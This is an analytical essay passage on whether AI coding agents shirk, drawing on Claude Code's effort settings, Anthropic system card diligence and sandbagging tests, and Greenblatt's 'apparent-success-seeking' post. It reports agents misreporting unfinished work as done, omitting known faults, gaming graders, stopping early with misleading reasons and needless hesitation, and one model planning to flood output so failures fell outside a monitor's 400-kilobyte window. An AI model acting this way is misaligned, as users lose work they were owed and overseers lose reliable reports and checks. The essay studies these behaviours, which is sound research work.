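The team's use of Claude was also changing. It ran one to three sessions at once in February and often more than ten in March. Requests to the model rose about eighty-fold, from 1,498 to 119,341, while the number of prompts people typed barely changed. A quarter of the March requests came from a project to coordinate many agents, and a quarter of all requests came from agents that other agents had started. The baseline is also small, at roughly 1,160 edits compared with nearly 15,000 in mid-March. A rate such as reads per edit can fall if the work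 is different or each session gets less human direction, though not merely because there are more edits.

Some of the measures are weaker than they look. Until 1 April, Claude Code's editing tool seems to have required Claude to open a file with the reading tool before changing it. If so, many edits to files "not recently read" were probably edits to files Claude had read earlier in a long session. The script's record is weaker still. The team wrote the script in response to the behaviour it was meant to catch and added each phrase after an incident, so those phrases were unsurprisingly rare beforehand. The script also counted every statement that a fault was already there as an excuse, although such statements are sometimes true. Its counts by type add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176, but the total is given as 173.

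Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report from logs supplied by a user who already believed Claude had got worse, and ended it with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". Anyone with the logs could still check the report's count of file reads, but the logs can't establish its claim that Claude skipped research because it lacked the "thinking budget". Claude's apologies for being "lazy and wrong" are also poor evidence, since it made them after the user had corrected it.

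Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. On 26 March the company had made subscribers use up their session allowances faster at busy times, which VentureBeat reports it did to manage growing demand. But there is little evidence in the logs that it rationed reasoning. After 8 March, the estimated length of reasoning was lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users expected. According to the report, early evening was the real peak and the large variation between hours pointed to rationing, but the highest hourly figure came from only 13 blocks of reasoning.

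Evidence from other people was mixed. On the BridgeBench benchmark, Opus 4.6 appeared to fall from 83.3 to 68.3 percent, but the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both, its score fell only slightly, from 87.6 to 85.4 percent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that people had got used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws. Growing familiarity can't explain the fall in reads per edit, which is a direct count over about 30,000 edits and the best evidence in the report. Claude was probably doing less research before each edit on this team's work, though the reasons are unclear.

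### Turns with no reasoning

A user on Hacker News sent Cherny the identifiers of five bad sessions. Anthropic's records showed that every request had gone out at high effort, so the lower default hadn't caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching to a fixed amount.

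After the fix, one person reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the sessions still got poor answers. The five sessions were picked because they were bad, so they can't show how often Claude skips its reasoning and still answers well. But in these sessions the user had asked for high effort, and the model allocated too little reasoning. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't discuss adaptive thinking.

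### An intermediary that chooses in secret

In the Claude Code incident, a company stood between users and the model and set the default effort level. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a more secretive version of this arrangement. A customer hires an intermediary, which chooses one of two language models and decides how many tokens to use. The customer can see how good the result is, but not which model produced it or how many tokens it took.

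They measure quality *q* as the percentage of questions answered correctly. For a given model, it rises with the number of tokens *x* according to

*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

where *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach and *k* sets how quickly it gets there. The customer pays the intermediary a share α of the value of the result. If each token costs *c*, the intermediary makes α*q* − *cx*. As in the earlier examples, it stops when the next token would cost more than it brings in, which happens at

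*x* = (1/*k*) ln(α/τ), where τ = *c*/(*Mk*)

If α is below τ, even the first token isn't worth buying.

The intermediary calculates this profit for both models and picks the more profitable one. This is usually the cheap model when the share is small and the better model when the share is large. The switching threshold is the share at which the two are equally profitable. There is no threshold if the better model is so cheap for its quality that it is always more profitable, or so expensive that it never is.

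One of Sreenivas and Larson's examples uses two Llama models on competition mathematics problems. The smaller model can reach 50 percent accuracy and the larger 82 percent. If one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer, a token costs the intermediary 0.005 with the smaller model and 0.02 with the larger. The intermediary also pays for the 134 and 177 tokens that the smaller and larger models, respectively, use before they get anything right. The estimated threshold is a share of 0.367.

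With the fitted numbers, an intermediary just below the threshold would use about 700 tokens on the small model and get 47 percent right. Just above it, the intermediary would use about 590 tokens on the larger model and get 70 percent right. So a customer who judged effort by counting tokens would think it had fallen when the intermediary had switched to the better model.

Her most profitable offer for the small model is a share equal to the square root of that model's τ, about 0.14, which leaves her about 37 after she pays the intermediary. She does better by offering 0.367, which gets her the larger model and leaves her about 45. The intermediary makes a profit of about 14, its agency rent. If she could see the intermediary's choices and pay only for the tokens, she would ask for about 800 tokens and keep about 62.

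Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning program play the intermediary, with its profit as the reward. After 2,000 rounds it switched models at a share of 0.409, not far from the predicted 0.367, and the results for most of the other pairs they tried were similarly close. The test supports their calculation, but they had given the program an effort cost and had mostly chosen token prices that would make switching profitable. The test doesn't show how often real companies switch models.

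If the customer paid only a fixed fee, the intermediary would spend no tokens, like the repairer on a flat 20. Subscribers can cancel, which gives the company some stake in quality even without a formal share, but only if they notice that the work has got worse. Sreenivas and Larson mostly assume that the customer sees quality at no cost, whereas Laurenzo couldn't establish what had gone wrong even with two months of logs.

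Claude Code also differed from Sreenivas and Larson's model in other ways. Anthropic announced the lower effort setting, most users could change it back, and the company didn't secretly replace Opus with a cheaper model for the whole job. A smaller complaint is closer to their case. InfoQ reports that users on Reddit found Claude Code passing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Using Haiku may be sensible for simple tasks, but users who don't know about it can't judge whether it suits theirs.

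### Who shirked

When Claude did less at medium effort, it was following the operator's setting. If anyone shirked, it was Anthropic. The company could have supplied more effort, since the high setting was still available, and it had a reason to supply less to subscribers, who pay a flat fee. According to Laurenzo's report, the team's March usage would have cost an estimated $42,121 at the prices Amazon charges for Claude, while the subscription cost $400. Amazon's prices aren't Anthropic's costs, but a very heavy subscriber is clearly expensive to serve.

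Anthropic denied that it had lowered the setting because it was short of computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports, however, that the company acknowledged demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. Anthropic said it wanted to shorten waits, but that motive is hard to separate from cutting costs, because using fewer tokens does both. Cherny mentioned cost, along with speed and intelligence, when describing medium effort.

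The order in which customers got high effort back also suggests that Anthropic may have been reluctant to pay for more tokens itself. Customers who used an API key, and so paid by the token, were in the first group, and individual subscribers were in the last. But subscribers have usage limits, which high effort uses up faster, and some had complained about this. Team customers, who were in the first group, also have subscriptions.

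It is harder to say whether users thought more effort was worth its drawbacks. Most stayed on medium after Anthropic made the setting more visible, which could mean they were satisfied or never thought about it. One programmer on Hacker News learned of the change only when the output got much worse, and lost about a day fixing the problems. In mid-April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop program or its office tool, Cowork, could not change the default.

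Concealment is the weakest part of the case against Anthropic, because the company announced the change in the product and in its release notes. A boiler company that tells customers its standard visit is now a quick look, and that they can still ask for a thorough service, has changed its terms and isn't shirking. But Anthropic told users only which setting they were on, not how much worse the work might be, and it hid the model's reasoning at about the same time. For users who missed the notice or couldn't change the setting, the result was much the same as shirking. Anthropic did respond to incentives, since it restored high effort after complaints and some cancellations.

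The other two changes, the bug and the word limit, fit the principal-agent model less well. Nobody chose the bug, and it used more tokens, so it didn't save effort. Claude also couldn't consult reasoning that the program had deleted, so its forgetfulness was a lack of capacity. The word limit was meant to save words, and it isn't in the release notes for 16 April, so users had less warning of it than of the lower default. But Anthropic didn't know that the limit made the code worse, and removed it after four days. Claude was obeying an instruction when it kept to the limit.

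Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models themselves weren't to blame. That is true of these three changes, but not necessarily of the turns with no reasoning. On those turns, the user had asked for high effort, Claude could do better, and the missing reasoning was hard to see. But nobody has shown that Claude's training discouraged reasoning, as a length penalty would, or that Claude would have reasoned more if it had expected a check. It may have misjudged which turns were easy.

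Anthropic has since changed the defaults again. When Claude Opus 4.8 came to Claude Code in May, its default effort was high, according to Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026). The later Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and always has adaptive thinking on, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Medium effort on a newer model may well produce better work than high effort did on Opus 4.6, so users can't tell from the name of the setting alone whether they are getting less.

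## Anthropic's tests of diligence in Claude Opus 4.8

About five weeks after explaining the drop in Claude Code's effort, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports how the company tested it before release, includes tests of whether it skimps on its work. Anthropic could set tasks whose answers it already knew, whereas Laurenzo had to work backwards from the logs of real projects, where nobody knew how much reading each edit needed.

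Opus 4.8 did better on these tests than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. But it also showed the strongest dislike of difficult tasks, which looks rather like the aversion to effort that AI models are supposed to lack.

### Noticing a problem and not reporting it

Anthropic introduces the tests by describing a common failure, in which Claude does what the user asked but leaves out a fact that would have changed the user's mind about how to do it. It says early versions of Claude left such facts out because they hadn't noticed them. Anthropic thinks newer models increasingly do notice and still keep quiet, perhaps because they are too narrowly focused on the task, or because "it would be an inconvenience to adjust to this new information". It therefore suggests treating many of these cases as failures of alignment (whether a model does what people want) rather than capability.

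This is mainly a claim about capacity, the first of the five conditions, since a model that has noticed a problem could have reported it. The word "inconvenience" also hints that the model is averse to effort, but Anthropic offers it only as a guess. A model with no such aversion would also stay silent if it focused narrowly on the task.

### The four tests

In the first test, Claude analyses data with a small program, which Anthropic either supplies or asks Claude to write. A few data points are faulty, and the supplied program handles them badly, for example by recording a broken measurement as zero. If eight thermometers read 20 degrees and two are broken, the program gives an average of 16 instead of 20. Claude has to notice the fault and correct it before reporting the number. Models that failed mostly noticed that the program's logic was questionable but reported the number anyway,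 and Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. This behaviour supports Anthropic's claim about capacity. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report a false number.

The second test checks whether Claude mentions important problems when it summarizes a coding session. Anthropic gives Claude the record of a session that went partly wrong, presented as Claude's own work. Some of the program's tests may be failing, a feature may be missing, or the model may have made a design decision without asking. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that Claude seems to have done a great job, but doesn't ask whether anything went wrong. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7 percent of cases, against 27.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that wasn't on general release. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but the drop from 27.6 to 3.7 percent is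 more than sevenfold.

Claude's summary shows whether Claude tells the user about a shortfall, which is evidence about concealment. It can't show how hard Claude would have worked, because Claude didn't do the work in the record. Claude probably didn't make the omissions to save effort, since mentioning a failed test takes about a sentence.

Anthropic calls the next test "lazy investigation". It says that when users ask about a program, Claude often guesses what a piece of code does instead of reading it. Anthropic therefore wrote small programs in which reasonable guesses are wrong. In one, a function silently caps a number that another part of the program passes to it. A model that doesn't read the function gives the uncapped value. To find the right value, the model has to follow the number through several files. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while the next best model, Opus 4.7, was wrong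 25 percent of the time.

Anthropic designed the test so that a model that shirks by guessing will almost always fail, which makes a right answer good evidence that the model read the code. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Anthropic counts each of them as a lazy investigation, but a model can open every file and still lose track of the number, so some of Opus 4.7's errors may reflect a lack of skill.

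The last test checks for overconfidence. A user asks for the exact command for a software tool that wasn't in the model's training data. In the first version, Claude can't look the command up and should admit that it doesn't know. In the second, the user quotes a slightly wrong command from a teammate, and Claude has the tools to check it. Opus 4.8 scored almost perfectly on both, and Anthropic reports a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7. Only the second version measures effort, because in the first the model can do no more than admit that it doesn't know.

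| Test | Opus 4.8 | Comparison | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | No false numbers | No earlier Claude model had a perfect score | Too little checking, or silence about a known fault |
| Summary of failed work | Problems omitted in 3.7% of cases | 27.6% for Mythos Preview | Silence about a shortfall |
| Lazy investigation | 0% wrong | 25% for Opus 4.7 | Too little reading, or too little skill |
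| Overconfidence | Near-perfect | More than ten times worse for Opus 4.7 | Guessing, with or without a chance to check |

Anthropic warns that these are relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are also short, so they predict less about long sessions, where Claude is most likely to fail in these ways. Anthropic does believe that the tests differ significantly from anything in the model's training, which makes it less likely that Opus 4.8's results simply reflect training on similar tests.

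The results also call for caution because a model with a considerable effort cost could still pass. Suppose that following the number through the files takes 2,000 tokens, and that the model would certainly answer wrongly without doing so. At the penalty of 0.0001 per token in the earlier invented example, the reading adds a penalty of 0.2 but gains 1, so a model trained under that penalty would read everything and get full marks. It would save effort on long problems where each token adds little, and in ordinary programs where a guess from a function's name is usually right. Anthropic's tests use small, misleading programs, so they don't cover either situation.

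### Complaints of early stopping

People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release were less impressed than the scores might suggest, and complained of "excessive hesitation and early stopping". The model often paused during a task to ask unnecessary questions, and sometimes told the user to go to bed. Anthropic says that none of the complaints was entirely new, and that some of the feedback did not match what it found when it tried to measure the same behaviour.

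A pause to ask a question isn't necessarily shirking, since it can save the user from an hour of work in the wrong direction. But Anthropic also published a review in which Mythos Preview compared a draft of the findings with the company's internal discussions. The review described a pattern, prominent inside the company, of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. It also said that reported evidence from the model's internal activity suggested "awareness of the shortcut". If that is right, Opus 4.8 could have continued and gave its user a misleading reason for stopping, which would meet the conditions of both capacity and concealment. The review gives no figures and a model wrote it, though Anthropic called it "broadly reasonable".

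Anthropic found another example while monitoring its staff's use of Opus 4.8. Somebody had set up a second model to stop Opus from finishing too soon, much as Laurenzo's team had done with a script. The second model read the last 400 kilobytes of the session and, if it found failing tests, told Opus to keep going. Opus opened the script behind these messages and decided that some of the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce so much clean output that the earlier failures would no longer be in the last 400 kilobytes.

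This is like the repairer faking the boiler's log. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. The plan may not have been a way of avoiding work, because the model had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that there was nothing left to fix. But the case does show that Opus 4.8 could work out what a monitor would see and change its output to match.

Anthropic also gives five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers, and labels two of them "Cheap verification skipped". A principal would want the model to make a worthwhile check that takes little effort. Although Opus 4.8 traced every number in the misleading programs, it evidently didn't always check its work elsewhere.

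### What the model expects a grader to check

Anthropic was most worried that Opus 4.8 had begun to reason about how somebody would score its work. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records from the model's training. In roughly 0.1 percent of training episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had already shown to be wrong.

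In one early case, the model was asked to add a post to a business's social media schedule. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but when the model considered whether to add the business's signature, it listed what "the grader probably checks". In another, it was setting up a web analytics query and had two equally valid ways to identify a goal. It picked the one it thought would be easier to defend to a grader, which did no harm.

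These cases came from early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear instances of such open reasoning in the finished model. Anthropic took the cases to imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. This is close to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's account of models that try to look successful. Anthropic also found that the finished model misled users about its work less often than earlier models did.

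The model didn't always write such thoughts down. Anthropic applied a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions to fifty points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In around 5 percent of episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was thinking about a grader that neither the instructions nor its visible text had mentioned. In 0.5 percent, including some where the instructions did mention grading, the model seemed to be trying to exploit the grader. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and these rates are averages over training, so they may not describe the finished model.

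A model's thinking about its grader is relevant to shirking when it leads the model to neglect what nobody will check. Such thinking is not in itself an aversion to effort, and an employee who wonders what the boss will look at may work harder as a result. A version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training gave a clear example of neglect on a biology task with two conflicting requirements. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the other "likely can't be literally verified by the grader offline either". This fits the economists' result that agents with several tasks favour those that are easier to check, and the model made its choice by thinking about consequences, as the strict reading of shirking requires. But because the requirements conflicted, the model would have had to sacrifice something even if it had no aversion to effort.

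One Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing how the model responds to incentives. Anthropic suppressed patterns in Opus 4.8's internal activity associated with being tested, being monitored or behaving differently under observation, while the model worked through 200 scenarios. Opus 4.8 became more likely to deceive users and to leave out things they needed to know. In the scenarios where behaviour worsened most, the model often identified a relevant problem in its reasoning, but then went ahead regardless or didn't mention the problem in its reply. The diligence tests check for this same failure. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested may modestly increase the model's "honesty, forthrightness, and thoroughness".

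If so, Opus 4.8 takes more care when it suspects it is being checked, and some of its success on the diligence tests may come from recognising them as tests. But the evidence is weak. Suppressing any pattern made the model's output somewhat worse, and suppressing patterns unrelated to testing also increased bad behaviour, though by less. And Anthropic used an earlier version of the model. A cleaner experiment would leave the model's internal activity alone and vary only how likely someone was to look at the work.

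### A dislike of difficult tasks

As part of a welfare assessment, Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 realistic ones. The 50 rounds of choices followed the format of a Swiss chess tournament, so tasks were mostly paired with others that had similar records of being chosen. Anthropic then used the results to calculate a rating for each task, similar to a chess player's rating.

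Tasks differ in many ways at once, so ratings alone can't show why the model prefers one to another. Anthropic therefore rewrote each of 50 tasks into versions that differed in a single respect, such as harmfulness or difficulty. It compared every version with the same set of reference tasks and recorded how often the model chose that version. Anthropic defines the preference slope as the average change in that rate for each extra point of difficulty.

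As an invented example, suppose a model chooses a task over the reference tasks 45 percent of the time at difficulty 1, 55 percent at difficulties 2 and 3, 45 percent at 4 and 30 percent at 5. The best-fitting straight line falls by 4 percentage points for every point of difficulty, so the model tends to choose harder tasks less often, even though it chooses moderate tasks more often than the easiest ones.

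All the Claude models in Anthropic's comparison had a curve for difficulty shaped roughly like an inverted U. Opus 4.8's curve peaked at a lower difficulty than the others and then fell most steeply. Opus 4.7 also showed an overall preference against difficult tasks, but a weaker one than Opus 4.8.

Some features of this result fit an effort cost quite well. An agent that likes a moderate challenge can still shirk when the principal wants a lot of effort, because it need only dislike effort beyond some level. The inverted U is therefore not evidence that Opus 4.8 lacks an effort cost.

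But choosing between tasks is different from choosing how hard to work on one. A repairer might prefer simple boilers and still service the complicated ones thoroughly, out of pride or because he has agreed to. Difficulty also isn't the same as effort. A hard puzzle can have a two-line solution, and renaming a thousand files one by one is easy but takes a long time. The curve for difficulty is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would mind renaming the files.

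The model may also be avoiding tasks on which it expects to fail. Anthropic found that, in real use, the model expressed negative feelings mostly because of repeated failure at a task. An agent that dislikes failure has a reason to work harder once it has started a task, which is the opposite of shirking. Opus 4.8's favourite tasks were also fairly demanding. They included helping a thesis student work out which graphs can be coloured under an unusual rule, and diagnosing a bug that appeared only on certain days.

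Anthropic says it didn't examine whether the model acts on its preferences consistently in other settings. The answer would matter for shirking, because a stated preference that never influences the work doesn't count as an effort cost on either the strict or the loose reading.

The diligence tests are some evidence that Opus 4.8's dislike of difficulty didn't influence its work. It disliked difficulty more than Opus 4.7 did, yet it investigated more thoroughly. If the dislike were making it cut corners, one would expect it to investigate less thoroughly, unless some other improvement in training had outweighed the effect. But following a number through a few small files is not very hard, and may fall in the range where Opus 4.8 prefers more difficulty to less. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how much the model dislikes particular long, hard tasks and then see whether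 it does less of the necessary checking on the ones it dislikes most.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test to influence what follows from the result. Developers worry about it mostly when they test for dangerous abilities. If a model showed that it could help make a biological weapon, its developer might add safeguards that restrict what it can do. A model might therefore do badly on purpose to avoid those restrictions.

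Anthropic looked for this in 780 records of such tests. Of these, 240 came from tests of AI research ability on the finished Opus 4.8, and 40 from a test of predictions about modified viruses used in gene therapy. The other 500 came from biology tests on the version without the usual safety training, which Anthropic used because the finished model sometimes refuses such tasks and so scores below its real ability. Mythos Preview graded every record from 0 to 10 for signs that the model refused, was deliberately inaccurate or unhelpful, or considered doing any of these. It also gave each record a general score for strangeness. A researcher read the five records that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

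In four of the five cases, the model was struggling with a task whose instructions may have been impossible to follow in full. One of these was the case in which it favoured the requirement that was easier to check. In the fifth, the model wrote a file with one trivial line repeated hundreds of times, blamed "an editor glitch" and then wrote a correct program. Anthropic found no clear sign of deliberate sandbagging.

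If the grader would have caught every case, finding none in 780 suggests a true rate below about 0.4 percent. But Anthropic calls the review lightweight, and the grader could judge only what was in the record. A model that deliberately gave a slightly worse answer, without reasoning about it in writing, would look the same as one that couldn't do better.

Sandbagging resembles shirking in that the agent could have done more, the principal wanted more, and the shortfall is hard to see. But the sandbagger's motive is to influence the principal's decision rather than to save effort on the task at hand. For example, a boiler repairer might deliberately botch his trial visit so that the company won't send him to the most complicated boilers. He doesn't mind doing a thorough service that morning, and botching it convincingly may take more care than doing it properly.

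The two also respond to checks in opposite ways. A shirker works harder if he thinks the householder is measuring the result, while a sandbagger does worse if he thinks the measurement counts. A bonus for good results helps with the shirker but may not influence the sandbagger, who has more to lose from a good result than the bonus is worth.

Scores can sometimes distinguish shirking from sandbagging. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses without thinking will be right about 25 percent of the time. A model that scores 5 percent over hundreds of questions must be doing enough work to identify the right answers and avoid them. But a careful sandbagger would aim for a more plausible score, so an unremarkable result can't rule out sandbagging.

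### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) repeats some of the diligence tests. Opus 5 spotted the problem in every flawed dataset, as did Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos 5. Opus 5 also scored almost perfectly on a revised overconfidence test, in which the model should read a tool's documentation before running a command that might change something.

Opus 5 also had a perfect score on lazy investigation, but Anthropic had replaced the test. In the new one, Claude has to find out why a job on a group of computers is failing, and confusing evidence may lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. The right course in every problem is to do nothing, so a model that never acts would get full marks without investigating. Anthropic accepts that the test measures reluctance to act as well as thoroughness, and says that Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on it by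 being more hesitant. Opus 5's score can't be compared with Opus 4.8's perfect score on the earlier test, which is better evidence of thoroughness.

Anthropic tested disclosure with a broad audit in which one model puts another through thousands of simulated situations and a judge scores the second model's behaviour. Opus 5 improved greatly on a measure called "failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior", but it sometimes confessed to its mistakes in an overdramatic or distracting way.

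The audit also found that Opus 5 reasoned about how to please a grader much less than earlier models did. But an early version of Opus 5 may be the closest case to shirking in any of these documents. While auditing expenses, the model noticed that one receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. Anthropic's translation of its internal activity at the same moment included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had told the model that there was a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

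Here the model had noticed the problem, the user would have wanted a correct total, and the omission was hard to see. The model also seems to have expected a lenient check. But Anthropic found the example by searching records it had already flagged as worrying, and the translation tool may misread what it translates. No one reran the task with a strict grader to see whether the note would appear. It is also doubtful that the model left the note out to save effort, since the note would have been only one sentence.

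Mythos 5 clearly preferred the hardest versions of tasks to the easiest, Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest, and Opus 5 had no clear preference. All three had perfect scores on the flawed data. In its broader tests of behaviour, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, despite their opposite preferences. This is only a handful of models, but so far a dislike of difficult tasks doesn't seem to predict careless work.

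Anthropic reviewed 850 records of tests for dangerous abilities in Opus 5, looking for signs of sandbagging, and its grader flagged 18. In 16 of those, the model found a way to score more points but decided against it because it thought the method would be cheating or would defeat the purpose of the task. It deliberately accepted a lower score to be faithful to the task and avoid misleading the testers. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

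Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, has no section on diligence tests. Anthropic reports little sign of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1 and fewer false claims to have finished a task than in earlier models. It also measured how often the model, without telling the user, used answers that had leaked into its coding environment. Mythos 5.1 did this about as often as most earlier models. Opus 5 did it much more often, despite its perfect or near-perfect scores for diligence.

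Newer models still reason about graders. At the start of Mythos 5.1's training with rewards, the model mentioned a grader in most of its long coding tasks, even though the instructions didn't mention one, and the rate stayed fairly constant throughout training. On matched coding tasks, the rate was similar to Opus 5's. It is far above the 0.1 percent for Opus 4.8, but that figure included only attempts to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task, while the newer one includes any reasoning about an unmentioned grader. Anthropic thinks most of this reasoning doesn't lead to cheating.

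Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks, where, according to its account of Opus 4.8, Claude is most likely to notice a problem and not report it. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a still newer model, compares models mainly by the work they complete. At high effort, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Both skill and effort can raise this score, so it doesn't show how often the model skips a check it could have made.

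## Agents that report unfinished work as done

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag any problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that it had done all 80 and supplied a full report. When the user looked more closely, Nolan writes, they found that Claude had opened only 11 of the files.

This comes close to the everyday idea of shirking. The user plainly wanted all 80 files read, and Claude's report made it hard to see that it hadn't read them all. Claude could presumably have opened a twelfth file, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it may have been near that limit or lost track of what it had read. Fortune got the story second-hand and printed no logs, so we don't know how much more text Claude could have taken in, whether it stopped to save effort, or whether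 it would have read more if it had expected the user to check.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the company's coding agent Codex often claimed in early testing to have completed tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that didn't exist. When the task is impossible, this isn't shirking, because the agent couldn't have done more. Similarly, a repairer who reports thoroughly servicing a boiler that doesn't exist is lying, but he hasn't skimped on the work.

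OpenAI addressed this problem in training by altering real programming projects and generating artificial ones, so that files were missing or the project wasn't the one the user had described. It penalized the model for reporting results that didn't match its actions and rewarded it for admitting what was missing. On artificial test cases, Codex went from correctly saying that it couldn't complete the task 15 percent of the time to 85 percent. Scoring a model's reports evidently makes false ones less common when the developer knows the truth. A developer could similarly check an agent's claim to have read 80 files against the log of files it opened.

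### Models that try to look successful

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks such reports are part of a wider pattern. His 2026 piece for the organisation, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes models that exaggerate their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the models behave as though they were trying to look successful, even at the expense of doing the work well. He attributes most of the behaviour to a mix of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think the models are plotting.

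His evidence comes mainly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often ran unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. The problem was worst on tasks that were large, unlike ordinary programming, or hard for a program to check. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. For example, someone building an attack on a computer system for security research may sensibly simulate some parts while working on others, but models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a complete success.

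Greenblatt found that a second copy of the model could review the work fairly well in simple cases. But models that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that unfinished work was done, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. A favorable review could also be a poor measure of progress, partly because the runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

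The user who made Claude Opus 4.6 undo its patch also said that, several times a week, it broke a test and then called the fault a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before. When the user asked it to replace a function throughout a program, it would add the new version, switch over some of the code and say the job was done. The user said that when there were more than about 100 places to change, it had never finished the job or admitted that it hadn't. A physicist who wrote a paper with Claude asked for a band on a graph showing three kinds of uncertainty. Claude dropped one kind because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Smoothing the curve took extra work and only improved the graph's appearance, so a wish to save effort doesn't explain it.

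These are anecdotes, and Greenblatt says his way of using the models probably makes the problem more common or easier to see. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mostly to Opus 4.6's ability to work with more text at once. If he is right, some of the earlier unfinished work was due to a lack of capacity.

One of his observations is closer to shirking than the rest. He says models "barely try at all" on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, while the same models can work extremely hard on difficult tasks that are relatively easy to check. If this is right, effort varies with how easily someone can check the result, as the principal-agent model would predict. He suspects that the low effort has partly separate causes from the exaggeration.

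### Why training might favour appearances

When a task is hard to check, finished work and a convincing imitation of it may get the same score. One reader who recommended Greenblatt's post argued that training then favours the imitation, because looking successful takes less effort than being successful.

Like the argument about breeding mice to solve mazes, this argument depends on a penalty on effort, such as a length penalty. But imitation can also score higher without one, because it still works on tasks that the model can't do. Suppose a model can complete only three in ten of its training tasks but can produce a convincing imitation of nine in ten. If the scorer can't tell imitations from completed work, honest work scores 0.3 on average and imitation 0.9, however many tokens each takes. Another writer argues that developers make this worse by training models on tasks the models nearly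 always fail, because models learn the most from those tasks.

This second route fits the Codex admission well, but it fits the 80 files less easily, because Claude can read files. It would apply there only if Claude had learned the habit on harder tasks and carried it over to an easy one.

### Replies from the laboratories

An employee of an AI company, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned", praised Greenblatt's post but thought it gave too little weight to what hasn't gone wrong. The employee thinks current models don't scheme against their training or their overseers, don't quietly try to influence the world beyond their task, and don't plan to cover up their mistakes. They also generally admit their mistakes when asked, in the employee's view.

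Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they don't try to hide them. He also thought some OpenAI models, perhaps older ones, had tried fairly hard to work out what a grader wanted. Another participant thought it very unlikely that current models are serious adversaries, and wanted researchers to concentrate on measuring and monitoring the problem so they would notice if this changed.

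These replies mostly concern how sinister the behaviour is, so they don't answer the complaints about careless work. The point about admitting mistakes matters more for shirking, because a model that tells the truth when asked is much easier to supervise. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports less reassuring results from later tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. An employer can't conclude from this that a coding agent would lie about unread files, but asking the agent is clearly not enough to find out whether it read them.

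Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and a 45 percent chance that it would be almost completely gone. He was much less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely left problems out of its summaries of failed work, which fits the hopeful part of the forecast, but in that test Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong.

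### An agent with several tasks

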